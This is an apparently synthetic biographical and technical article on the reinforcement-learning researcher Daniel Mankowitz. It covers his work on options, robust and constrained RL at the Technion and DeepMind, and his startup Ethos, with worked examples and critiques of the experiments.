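# Daniel J. Mankowitz: a research career from the Technion to DeepMind and Ethos

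## Who Daniel Mankowitz is: the career record and the basic ideas of the field

Daniel J. Mankowitz is a computer scientist who specializes in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Ethos, a London company that uses AI to match experts with clients who pay for their knowledge. He held that post in May 2026, according to Tech.eu's *AI consulting startup co-founded by DeepMind scientist lands $22.75M Series A*. Until 2024 he worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he was lead author of the paper on AlphaDev, a system that found faster ways for computers to sort short lists. He joined DeepMind after a doctorate at the Technion, the institute of technology in Haifa, Israel.

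### Early papers and the doctorate

Mankowitz's first listed paper, *Mobile device-based cellular network coverage analysis using crowd sourcing* (Mankowitz and Paverd, 2011), is about assessing a network's coverage from its users' own phones. He and Paverd presented the work at the EUROCON conference in Lisbon in April 2011.

By 2012 he was at the University of Edinburgh, where he wrote a master's thesis in artificial intelligence on how the Nao, a small humanoid robot, can work out its position from camera images. A year later, he and Ramamoorthy published a paper on the same problem, *BRISK-Based Visual Feature Extraction for Resource Constrained Robots*, using images from RoboCup, a competition in which robots play football. The robot stores pictures of its surroundings along with the place each one shows. To find its position, it has to decide which stored picture overlaps the current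 camera image. The Nao's processor was slow and its camera delivered 30 frames a second, which left 33 milliseconds to process each frame.

The two researchers started from BRISK, an algorithm that finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each as a string of 512 bits, so that a computer can compare two points by counting the bits that differ. They simplified it by dropping the search at several image scales and the correction for rotation. They also processed only the top 300 of the image's 480 rows, because ceiling lights stay in place while things below them move. They then used two simple geometric checks to remove implausible matches.

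On images from a RoboCup pitch, Mankowitz and Ramamoorthy's method scored 97.2%, against 74.0% for a method from rUNSWift, one of the competing teams. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of overlapping pictures is rated a closer match than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't overlap. The lead shrank to about two points in a large hall and about four in an office. Part of the gap on the pitch may come from tuning, since Mankowitz and Ramamoorthy searched for the best settings for their own method on pitch images but ran the rival with its recommended settings. Speed was also a concern. The slowest average time to compare a single pair of pictures was 12.8 milliseconds on a computer about 2.5 times faster than the Nao robot, or roughly 32 on the Nao. The robot would have to stand still while the method ran. The experiments used real images from a robot but tested only picture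 matching. The module that would turn matches into a position on a map was still in progress.

In October 2013 Mankowitz moved to the Technion to study under Shie Mannor, a professor of electrical engineering who works on decisions under uncertainty. Mannor's page, *Shie Mannor*, lists the doctorate under February 2018 with the thesis title "On Temporal Abstraction for Dynamic Decision Problems". Temporal abstraction means treating a course of action, such as crossing a bridge, as one decision instead of hundreds of separate steps. In RL, such a reusable course of action is called an option, or skill.

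### DeepMind and the main collaborators

Mannor also records that Mankowitz's first position after the doctorate was as a researcher at Google DeepMind. Published accounts disagree on several points, including how long he stayed there. Tech.eu's *AI startup co-founded by DeepMind scientist surfaces from stealth with $3.25m fundraise* says six years, ending in 2024. *Our Investment in Ethos AI* (2025), published by General Catalyst, the venture capital firm that led Ethos's first funding round, also says six. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which led the second round, says "nearly a decade". February 2018 to the end of 2024 is less than seven years, so that can't be right unless it counts years when he was still a doctoral student in Haifa. Mannor gives his dates as Mankowitz's supervisor and has no company to promote.

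His job title is less certain. Tech.eu calls him a former research scientist, while James Lo, the other founder of Ethos, has described him as "a staff scientist from DeepMind", a more senior grade. He may have held both titles at different times.

General Catalyst describes his DeepMind work as running from YouTube to Gemini, Google's family of large AI models. The online bibliography *Daniel J. Mankowitz* includes papers on video compression, the cooling of commercial buildings and the magnetic control of fusion reactors. It lists at least 45 papers between 2011 and 2024, though some appear twice, once as a preprint and again as a conference paper. TNW's *Ethos lands $22.75m Series A to fix what AI broke about hiring* (2026) says he spent years on AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess, shogi and Go without records of human games. This appears to be a mix-up, since the bibliography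 has no AlphaZero paper. The confusion probably arose because it does include the paper on AlphaDev, which adapts AlphaZero's method.

Five researchers' names repeatedly appear alongside Mankowitz's. Mannor supervised his doctorate and co-wrote much of the resulting work. Chen Tessler, another of Mannor's doctoral students, worked on narrowing the gap between RL theory and what researchers observe in practice. Timothy Mann was a postdoctoral researcher with Mannor when Mankowitz arrived. Mann writes in *Dr. Timothy A. Mann* that he joined DeepMind in January 2015 and left for Meta in autumn 2021, so he and Mankowitz were colleagues at both the Technion and DeepMind. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Mankowitz wrote with Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and Todd Hester, lists nine obstacles to using RL outside the laboratory.

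### Ethos

Ethos began as an expert network, a business that finds specialists for clients who want to question them, usually by telephone. An investment fund considering a hospital chain, for example, might pay for an hour with someone who used to run one. Lo had been a customer of such networks at the consultancy McKinsey and then at the investor SoftBank. In Klein's interview *James Lo*, he said an hour cost $1,000 to $2,000 and called the process archaic, with emails going back and forth and no transcripts at the end. The idea for Ethos, which he said came when he met Mankowitz, was that AI agents could find the experts, interview them and organise the answers so that a computer could search them.

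According to TNW, Ethos uses a voice agent to interview each expert at length and draw out knowledge that a CV leaves out. Its software also reads the expert's existing work, including academic papers, code, blog posts and conference talks. Ethos then matches the combined profile against requests from clients, which now include consulting, market research surveys, full-time jobs and data labelling for AI systems, as well as calls. AI laboratories are among the clients because they need material from people who know medicine, law or finance to train models in those fields. Other clients include hedge funds, private equity firms and consultancies.

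Ethos announced its first funding, $3.25 million, in March 2025. In May 2026 it announced $22.75 million in a Series A, the round in which a young company usually raises money to expand. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and General Catalyst, the trading firm XTX and the investment firm Evantic joined. The two rounds add up to $26 million, but Tech.eu gives the total as "around $30m", which either is rounded up or includes money that Ethos never announced.

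The company's founding date is uncertain. Lo left his previous business, a mentoring platform called Mana, in 2023, and General Catalyst met the two founders in 2024, the year Mankowitz left DeepMind. A founding in 2024 fits these dates best, though the pair could have started planning in 2023. TNW and UKTN's *Ethos raises £16.7m to replace CVs with its AI agent* (2026) both place the first funding round in 2024. This may not conflict with the announcement of March 2025, since startups often close a round months before they publicise it. General Catalyst also calls Mankowitz a "second-time founder" without naming his first company (Mana was Lo's).

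Sources disagree about how fast Ethos is growing. General Catalyst reported in March 2025 that more than 17,000 experts had signed up in total. For May 2026, Tech.eu and TNW both report the company's own figure of more than 5,000 new experts a week, while a16z reports more than 35,000 a week. The lower figure is safer to use because two outlets attribute it to the company, while a16z, an investor in Ethos, gives no source for the higher one. A typo or a later count could explain the difference.

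TNW reports that the average expert makes £4,500 a month through Ethos, but that average must cover only those who get paid work. If it covered everyone who signed up, then after four months of recruiting 5,000 experts a week, Ethos would be paying them more than £350 million a month, when it had just raised £16.7 million. A prospective expert would most want to know how many of those who sign up get paid work.

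Regulators also scrutinize software that decides who gets an opportunity. TNW points out that if Ethos's matching counts as high-risk under the employment provisions of the EU's AI Act, the company will have to document the system, submit it to audits and explain its results. UKTN noted that Britain's data regulator asked businesses in March 2026 to review how they automate hiring.

### Reinforcement learning through one example

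A standard first exercise in RL is to balance a pole hinged to the top of a cart, which runs on a short track. Fifty times a second, the program controlling the cart, called the agent, pushes it left or right. The agent's only feedback is a reward of 1 for each push that leaves the pole standing and 0 when the pole falls, which ends the attempt.

Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Meuleau, Kaelbling and colleagues describe MDPs as a framework for planning and decision problems "in the presence of uncertainty". An MDP consists of:

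- the states, here four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and the rate at which the angle is changing;
- the actions, push left and push right;
- the transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- the rewards.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the cart got there. The state therefore has to include the speeds, because a photograph of an upright pole doesn't show whether the pole is still or swinging.

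The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. "Push towards the side the pole leans to" is a simple policy, and a fairly sensible one, since it moves the cart back under the pole. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards of an attempt into a single number, the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. With γ = 0.99, a policy that keeps the pole up for 10 steps has a return of about 9.6, one that keeps it up for 200 steps has a return of about 87, and one that never drops it has a return of 100. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the ways chance may play out.

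The agent has to work backwards from each fall, because the push that caused it may have come many steps earlier. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for any action in the new state.

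Suppose the pole leans right and the agent's estimate for both pushes is 20. It pushes right, the pole stays up, and the best estimate in the new state is 30. The fresh estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.7, and if the agent moves its old estimate a tenth of the way toward that, the estimate for pushing right rises to 21.07. On another attempt it pushes left in the same state and the pole falls. The fresh estimate is 0, so the estimate for pushing left drops to 18. From then on the agent prefers to push right in that state, though it still has to try pushing left occasionally in case its estimates are wrong. Over many attempts, the lower estimates caused by falling spread back to the states that lead up to a fall.

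Meuleau and colleagues note that traditional methods solve an MDP in reasonable time relative to its size, but that many practical problems have too many states to list. Even the pole problem has 100 million states if each of its four numbers can take 100 values. Deep RL replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which can produce an estimate for a state not seen in training based on similar states.

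Learning this way takes many failed attempts. Ten thousand attempts of ten seconds each would take more than a day on a real cart, with someone standing by to pick up the pole. So researchers usually train the agent in a simulator, a program that calculates the next state from equations of motion, and then move the finished policy to the machine. The equations never match the machine exactly. The simulated pole may be half a metre long and the real one 70 centimetres, or the track may have friction that the equations leave out, and a policy that never failed in training can then drop the pole within seconds. Mankowitz worked on this mismatch at both the Technion and DeepMind by training robust policies, which are trained to balance a range of poles instead of just one.

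## Doctoral work at the Technion: theory and small simulations of reusable skills

Mankowitz's main subject at the Technion was options, or reusable skills. In his early papers he looked for ways to repair options that a designer had got wrong, and then for ways to learn them from scratch. He came to robustness only towards the end of his doctorate.

### What an option is and why it speeds up planning

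Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) described options as policies for acting over a period of time, with examples that run from picking up an object to travelling to a distant city. An option has three parts:

- the initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start it;
- the policy π, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- the termination rule β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

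For an office robot, a "leave the room" option could start anywhere in the room, steer the robot towards the doorway and stop once it reaches the far side. A single action is also an option, one that stops after one step, so an agent can choose among single actions and longer options in the same way.

The gain in speed is easiest to see in value iteration, a planning method that starts with a guess at the value of every state and sweeps over them repeatedly, updating each from the states the agent can reach next. Take a corridor of 100 cells with a reward at the far end. With single steps, each sweep carries the reward's influence back by one cell, so the first cell feels it after 100 sweeps. With an option that walks to the next door, and a door every 20 cells, five sweeps are enough. The value of choosing option o in state s is

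Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)]

where k is the number of steps the option runs, s′ is the state where it stops, and the maximum is over the options o′ available there. Any error in the guess about s′ shrinks by a factor of γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, that is 1% per sweep for a single step and about 18% for a 20-step option.

*Scaling Up Approximate Value Iteration with Options* (Mann and Mannor, 2014) showed that options can speed up planning even when they are poor and can start only from scattered states, as long as the initial value estimates are pessimistic.

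### When to stop and where to start

A plan made only of options is limited by those options. If every bus runs to its terminus without stopping, no combination of lines will get a passenger to a shopping centre halfway along. *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2014) uses this example to study when an agent should abandon an option partway. Sutton and colleagues had already proposed stopping option o in state s if another option has a higher value there, that is, if Q(s, o) < max Q(s, o′), but they had analysed only a single application of this rule. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor built the rule into value iteration, so that the stopping points improved along with the value estimates. They proved that this process converges to the best plan obtainable by changing the stopping rules alone, at roughly the speed of ordinary value iteration in the worst case.

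Repeated interruption also chops long options into short ones and loses the speed that made them useful. The researchers therefore added a penalty, so that an option stops early only if the gain exceeds a threshold, which is highest when the option has just begun. With the penalty, they could prove convergence only to a local optimum, a solution the procedure can't improve further although a better one may exist.

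They tried both versions on two small problems that the starting options could not solve. In the first, four bus routes ran north, south, east and west through a grid of city blocks without ever stopping. Both versions found stops that got passengers to their destination by an optimal route, and the penalised version used fewer stops. In the second, a warehouse manager could refill the stock or order nothing. An order cost 20 plus 0.2 per unit, while running out cost 100 plus 10 per unit of unmet demand. The version without a penalty found the best times to reorder, and heavier penalties gave longer options but worse results. The planner had a known model of each problem, which a real bus company or warehouse seldom has.

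This method changed the point at which an option stops but kept the policy the designer wrote. In *Bootstrapping Skills*, Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2015) learned the policies too. Their algorithm improves a set of simple skills over repeated rounds, with each skill building on the others. They proved that the combined policy is near-optimal.

*Adaptive Skills Adaptive Partitions (ASAP)* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2016) presents a method meant to learn both skills and the regions where each one applies. According to the survey *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), skill-learning methods generally learn only a skill's policy, not where to start and stop it.

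ASAP divides the state space with hyperplanes, which on a floor plan are just straight lines. One line makes two regions, and K lines give up to 2ᴷ, each with its own skill. The agent doesn't switch abruptly at a line. Far to one side it is almost certain to use that side's skill, and on the line itself the odds are even. Its policy is a weighted mixture:

π(a | s) = Σᵢ p(i | s) σᵢ(a | s)

Here p(i | s) is the probability of using skill i in state s, and σᵢ(a | s) is the probability that skill i then chooses action a. Both vary smoothly with their parameters, so the researchers could use policy gradient, a method that repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return. They adjusted the lines and the skills together and proved convergence to a local optimum.

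In the simplest test, the agent had to reach a goal in a space split into two rooms by a wall. Each skill moved the agent north, south, east or west with the same probabilities everywhere, so neither skill could solve the task alone. Mankowitz and colleagues gave the agent one line and two skills, initially badly placed, and it moved the line until the two skills together performed near-optimally. They also ran tests with three rooms and with a simulated football striker facing a goalkeeper and up to two defenders.

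The anonymous reviews published by NIPS (2016), which accepted the paper, are a good guide to its limits. One reviewer's chief concern was that the number of skills grows exponentially with the number of lines, so ten lines would mean storing and training 1,024 skills. The designer also has to choose the number of lines, and the algorithm can't add more. The same reviewer found the evidence for reuse uneven. In the three-room test the agent used one skill in two regions, "which is cool", but when the researchers flipped the two-room layout, it kept the line and relearned both skills on opposite sides, "which is less cool". Another reviewer pointed out that the actions in the football test were ready-made skills, which kept that problem simple as well.

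### Minecraft: storing and reusing skills

Tessler, Givony and colleagues (2016) tested skill reuse directly, and with far more states, in *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft*. Mankowitz was one of four equal contributors. The agent saw the last four frames of the video game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and had six actions: move forward, turn left or right by 30 degrees, and break, pick up or place a block.

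The team first trained a separate deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that does Q-learning from images, on each of several short tasks, such as finding a room's exit or picking up a block. They then trained a controller that could choose a single action or one of these skill networks. A chosen skill ran until it terminated, and then the controller chose again.

Keeping a full network for every skill uses more memory with each new skill, so they also tried distillation, in which one "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of several "teacher" networks. The student shared its inner layers across all the skills and had a separate output layer for each.

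The team tested the controller on two longer tasks. In the first, the agent had to get through two rooms. The second had three rooms and gave no positive reward until the agent had found its way past obstacles, collected a block, broken a door and placed the block. The baseline for the three-room task was a double DQN, a DQN variant that curbs over-optimistic estimates.

| Task | Agent | Success rate |
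|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | Plain DQN, after 39 rounds of training | 50% |
| Two rooms | One-room navigation skill, no further training | 67.65% |
| Two rooms | Controller with that skill, after 1 round | 73.08% |
| Two rooms | Controller with that skill, after 39 rounds | 76% |
| Three rooms | Double DQN without skills | Did not solve the task |
| Three rooms | Controller with separate skill networks | 85% (± 10) |
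| Three rooms | Same, with the controller trained as a double DQN | 91% (± 4) |
| Three rooms | Same, with distilled skills | 94% (± 4) |

The most striking figure is the 67.65%, because a network trained only in one room, with a different-looking exit, beat a network trained on the two-room task itself. Tessler and colleagues blame the plain network's trouble on the identical walls, which made it hard to tell one position from another.

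The distilled version outperformed the separate networks, but the difference is within the spread of five runs and may be chance. Distillation made most of the skills worse when each was tested alone. Success at navigation fell from 94.6% to 81.5%, and at breaking and placing blocks from 100% to 78.5%. The controller could probably make up for this because it could also use single actions, and by the end of training it used skills only about 20% of the time.

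The comparison favours the controller in one respect, because the count of rounds leaves out the earlier training of its skills on short tasks that the researchers picked to suit the rooms. The double DQN also solved the three-room task when the team gave it extra rewards, though it took so much longer that they omitted the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ready-made skills speed up learning, but weaker evidence that the long task cannot be learned without them.

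### Robust options

None of these papers dealt with a machine that moves differently from its simulator. For that, Mankowitz turned to robust MDPs, an existing framework in which the designer supplies an uncertainty set U, a collection of ways the system might behave, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over P in U of E(G | π, P) ]

G is the return and P is one possible set of transition probabilities. Suppose U contains a short pole and a long one. Policy A returns 100 on the short pole and 40 on the long one, while policy B returns 70 and 60. The worst case is 40 for A and 60 for B, so the robust choice is B.

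Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Options*, applied this objective to options. One of their motivations was the factory that replaces a robot with a new one of slightly different dimensions. Their algorithm, Robust Options Policy Iteration, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current options in the nominal model, the designer's single best guess at the system, and record what happens.
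2. Estimate the value of each state pessimistically. For each recorded step, work out the expected value of the next state under every model in U, and use the lowest.
3. Adjust the options by policy gradient to raise these pessimistic values.

Step 2 takes the minimum again at every time step, as if an opponent could swap the pole between pushes. This makes the calculation manageable, but the result can be more pessimistic than assuming the worst single pole throughout.

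The researchers proved that the gradient of the robust objective goes to zero, so the options settle at a point where small changes no longer improve that objective. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the value estimates have converged before each adjustment to the options.

In their first experiment, they trained ASAP, with no robustness added, on a half-metre pole and tested it on poles of up to five metres. Surprisingly, it balanced them all. A plot showed that it had learned to divide the possible states with a single line, always pushing left on one side and right on the other. A longer pole moves the system to a slightly different state, but usually one on the same side of the line, so the agent still makes the right push. The paper says such coarse methods may sometimes get robustness "for free". However, all the test poles were at least as long as the training pole, and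 long poles topple more slowly, so the result may not hold for shorter ones.

Deep networks did not get this benefit. In the second experiment, one network had to learn both pole balancing and Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing up to a given height using only a motor at its elbow. A plain DQN wavered between the two tasks and did neither well. Giving each task its own final layer, treated as an option, solved both under training conditions, but performance fell as the arm grew heavier and fell severely as the pole grew longer. With the pessimistic update added, the network coped with poles from 0.5 to 5 metres and arm masses from 1 to 5.5 kilograms.

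This clearly supports the pessimistic update but provides less evidence about options, since each "option" was a whole task and the agent never had to use several in sequence. The robust network also had an advantage because its uncertainty set came from nearly the same range of lengths and masses as the test.

### The soft-robust alternative

Preparing for the worst can be too cautious. Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, compare it to someone who chooses a safe teaching job over a start-up that might make a fortune or go bankrupt. Their soft-robust objective replaces the minimum with a weighted average over the uncertainty set:

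max over π of [ Σ w(P) E(G | π, P) ]

where w(P) is the weight on model P and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights on the two poles, policy A averages 70 and policy B 65, so the choice flips to A. It stays with A as long as the short pole has a weight above 0.4. The designer now has to supply those weights as well as the set, and if they are wrong the agent may do badly on exactly the pole it meets.

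Derman and colleagues also strengthened the theory. They point out that the convergence proof for robust options covers only policy updates. Their own proof covers learning the policy and the value estimates at the same time, and shows that the algorithm ends up close to a local maximum if the error in approximating the values is small enough.

They compared ordinary, robust and soft-robust agents on a one-decision version of the career choice, on pole balancing and on swinging up a pendulum of uncertain mass. The ordinary agent generally did best near the training conditions and got worse further from them. The robust agent was steadier but scored lower. The soft-robust agent mostly came in between, and it beat the ordinary agent on longer poles. The pendulum results are less reliable, because scores varied so much that the team reported each agent's best 200-episode average. *Learning Robust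 Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019), which cites both papers, considers a different criterion, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

Small tasks suit this kind of research because the experimenter can change one thing at a time. When only the pole's length differs between training and test, a drop in the score must come from the length, and a policy with two regions is simple enough to plot and understand. But the experimenter also knows the equations, and so can write an uncertainty set that contains the test system. On a real cart, a sticky wheel or a delay in the motor may be missing from every model in the set, and then neither the worst case nor the average accounts for it. The theorems only concern whether training converges, so they can't show that the set was the right one.

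Mankowitz was already publishing with DeepMind in February 2018, the month his doctorate ended. *Unicorn* (Mankowitz, Žídek and colleagues, 2018) trained a single network on four linked tasks in a 3D world, where the agent had to collect a key, a lock, a door and a chest in that order. The network learned about all four tasks from the same experience. The agent collected an average of 4.75 chests per attempt, compared with 0.05 for an agent trained on the chest task alone.

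## Simulation studies at DeepMind: robustness, safety constraints and the obstacles to real-world use

At DeepMind, Mankowitz continued to study what happens when an agent is used outside the simulator it trained in. He used larger simulated machines and also worked on limits to what an agent may do.

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problems behind much of this work. RL had reached superhuman skill in systems that researchers could simulate well, but industry had been slow to take it up. Real systems are often slow, fragile or expensive to run, and they rarely come with a good simulator. The paper lists nine challenges:

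1. learning from fixed records of how an earlier controller ran the system;
2. learning on the real system from little data;
3. handling many measurements and many controls at once;
4. keeping to safety limits that the agent should never, or rarely, break;
5. coping with things that no sensor measures, such as wear in a motor, and with behaviour that changes over time;
6. pursuing goals that conflict or that nobody has fully specified;
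7. giving operators explanations of what the agent does;
8. choosing each action in time, which may mean within milliseconds;
9. coping with delays, such as a recommendation whose effect on a user takes weeks to show.

### Safety as a limit apart from the reward

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester treat safety as a set of limits separate from the reward, for example on a system's temperature, the force of a robot's contact with an object, or the charge left in a battery. If dangerous behaviour only loses points, an agent may accept the penalty whenever the reward is large enough.

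The framework for this is the constrained MDP, which existed long before their paper. It adds a cost c to an ordinary MDP. With one limit, the problem is:

max over π of J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ α

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected cost and α is the limit. The cost can be a total, an average or a probability, and a system can have several costs, each with its own limit.

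The three researchers held that for many applications safety "can be much more important than maximizing returns", and that it matters during learning as well as afterwards. They allowed for a backup controller that takes over when the agent breaks a limit, but thought the agent shouldn't rely on it. They also saw a practical obstacle in that operators often assume safety limits without writing them down, and their records contain few violations to learn from. Where small violations are tolerable, they suggested learning policies for a range of limits, so that the user can see how much return is lost under each one.

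These positions, which Mankowitz shares with his co-authors, concern keeping a particular machine or product within bounds. His papers on robustness and constraints discuss robot joints, cooling plants and product metrics, not wider questions of AI risk or governance.

### Putting the challenges into a simulator

Mankowitz was one of three equal contributors to the follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020). The team built eight of the nine challenges into simulated control tasks and released the code. They left out explainability because they had no objective way to score it. Their experiments used four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. The top score on each is 1,000.

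The team simulated delays by holding back observations, actions or rewards for a number of steps. They froze sensor readings or replaced them with a default value, added random noise, and padded the observations with meaningless numbers. To simulate wear, they changed a property of the machine between attempts, such as the length of the pole or the friction in a joint. To test learning from records, they trained a new agent only on saved attempts by partly trained agents.

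They tested two leading algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Each trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the return from the policy's actions. D4PG's actor picks one action in each state, while DMPO's gives a probability distribution over actions. The agents trained for 30,000 attempts per task, with five repeats.

Some challenges did little harm on their own. The agents learned to ignore the meaningless numbers, and on the simpler tasks they tolerated rewards that arrived dozens of steps late. Much shorter delays in observations or actions reduced their performance. On every task, D4PG failed to learn from recorded data.

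The combined test was far harder. Its "easy" version delayed observations and actions by three steps and rewards by ten, and added ten meaningless numbers, slight noise, occasional sensor faults and small changes to the machine. The agents had come close to their best scores with each of these difficulties alone, but the combination cut D4PG's score from 860 to 482 on the cart and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid, and DMPO's humanoid score from 788 to 1.3.

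Neither algorithm was designed for these conditions, and the team had tuned both on the undisturbed tasks, so the scores are a starting point for other researchers rather than the best RL can do. The combined test also left out safety limits, which the team studied separately. They first counted how often agents that ignored the limits broke them, then added a bonus to the reward for keeping them. When the bonus was large enough, the agents respected the limits but neglected the task, so a designer using this method has to find the right bonus size by trial and error.

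### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Mankowitz had already worked on finding that weight automatically. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, put a price λ on cost and let the algorithm adjust the price during training. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier. Their method, RCPO, repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts and records the reward r and the cost c of each step.
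2. The critic learns to predict the discounted total of the penalised reward, r − λc.
3. The actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.
4. The algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − α)), where η is a small step size.

The critic learns fastest and λ changes slowest, which gives the policy time to adapt to one price before the next.

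Suppose policy A has an expected return of 10 and a cost of 0.5, policy B has a return of 8 and a cost of 0.1, and the limit is 0.2. Only B meets the limit. With the penalty, A scores 10 − 0.5λ and B scores 8 − 0.1λ, so B is better once λ exceeds 5. Training starts at λ = 0, so the agent chooses A and exceeds the limit by 0.3. If η is 0.1, each update adds 0.03 to λ, and the agent switches to B after 167 updates.

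B's cost is below the limit, so λ falls by 0.01 per update until A looks better again. With only these two policies to choose from, λ hovers around 5 and the agent uses A about a quarter of the time. Its average cost is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2, exactly the limit. A neural network can change its policy in small steps, so it may settle on a policy between A and B.

Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO converges, with probability 1, to a policy that meets the limit, provided that λ changes ever more slowly relative to the policy and a further assumption holds. A critic can learn a discounted sum of costs step by step, but it can't learn every kind of limit that way, so RCPO trains the critic on the discounted sum and uses the real limit only to update λ. The theorem therefore assumes that wherever training can no longer reduce the discounted cost by small changes, the policy already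 meets the real limit. For a robot with a limit on motor force, a policy that applies no force minimises the discounted cost and meets the limit, so the assumption holds if training can always reach such a policy. If the assumption fails, the penalty still discourages high-cost behaviour, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the policy will meet the limit. Even when the assumption holds, the resulting policy may not be the best one that meets the limit.

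The first test was a grid world in which a Mars rover had to reach a goal. Shorter routes passed more rocks, hitting a rock ended the attempt, and the rover moved at random 5% of the time. The researchers set the permitted chance of a crash at 1% in one experiment and 50% in another. In both, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than the standard Lagrange method, which uses no critic.

They then trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque, or turning force, below 25% to protect the motors. For comparison, they trained agents with λ fixed at 0, 0.00001, 0.1 or 100. The table compares RCPO with the best-scoring fixed-λ agent that met the limit.

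| Robot | RCPO torque | RCPO reward | Best reward with a fixed λ that met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Walker | 25.2% | 591.6 | 3,364.1 |
| Hopper | 26% | 1,138.5 | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | None met it |
| Half-cheetah | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,031.5 | 1,012.2 |

RCPO's strongest result is on the humanoid, where no fixed penalty weight kept the agent under the limit. But three of the six RCPO agents finished slightly above the 25% limit, and the researchers' own rule was to count only results at or below it. On the walker, an agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as RCPO. Chance also seems to affect the results considerably. A penalty weight of 0.00001 should make almost no difference, yet the swimmer's reward was 65.1 with it and 94.4 without it, so the narrow lead on the ant means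 little. The tests do support the researchers' main complaint about fixed penalty weights, because a weight of 0.1 suited the ant and ruined the half-cheetah's performance.

### Robust control of larger machines

The agents in Mankowitz's doctoral work on robustness chose from a short list of actions, such as pushing left or right. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) applied the same worst-case objective to machines with continuous controls, where the agent also decides how hard to push.

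Their agent acted only in the nominal simulator. After each action, the program also calculated where the machine would have ended up in three altered versions, for example with three different pole lengths, and trained the critic on the lowest of the three resulting values. A soft-robust version used the average of the three instead. The team built this into an algorithm called MPO and later into a second one, which suggests that the idea can work with more than one method.

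They tested it on nine simulated tasks, with five runs per task and 30,000 attempts per run. In the cart task, the uncertainty set contained poles of 0.5, 1.9 and 2.1 metres, and the test poles measured 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 metres. The walker trained with thighs of 22.5 to 25 centimetres and was tested with thighs of 35 to 40 centimetres. This was a harder test than the one in his doctoral work, where the training and test ranges nearly matched.

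The robust agent outscored the ordinary one on all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary one on all but the cheetah task, but never beat the robust one. In the walker task, the robust agent learned to drag a leg, while the ordinary agent walked normally. The team also trained a simulated hand with 20 controls to turn a cube to a chosen position, and the robust agent's advantage was larger with smaller cubes.

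Mankowitz and colleagues checked two simpler explanations for the robust agent's results on the cart and pendulum tasks. The robust agent sees three outcomes per action, so they gave the ordinary agent three times as many attempts, which didn't help. They also tried domain randomisation, a common technique in which the agent trains on all the altered machines and averages what it learns. An agent trained this way scored well below the robust agent.

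The comparison favoured the robust agent because the ordinary agent trained only on the version of the machine furthest from the test, such as the half-metre pole. When the team trained the ordinary agent on the middle or longest pole instead, it did about as well as the robust agent on the cart. On the pendulum, the robust agent stayed well ahead even when the ordinary agent trained on the middle version. Some of the robust agent's lead on the other tasks may therefore come from the choice of training version for the ordinary agent.

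### Keeping to limits on a changed machine

A policy that respects a limit in the simulator may break it on a machine that behaves differently. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) confirmed this in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* by training agents to meet a limit and then altering the simulated machines. As the changes grew, returns fell and the agents exceeded the limit by more.

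The team's remedy was to be pessimistic about both quantities. Their method, R3C, estimates the lowest return and the highest cost over the uncertainty set, and raises λ whenever the highest cost exceeds the limit. The two worst cases can come from different versions of the machine. They trained agents with three versions and tested them on nine or ten others, across six tasks. These are the averages for agents built on D4PG:

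| What the agent is robust about | Return | Overshoot of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 673 | 0.18 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 |
| Return and cost | 734 | 0.10 |

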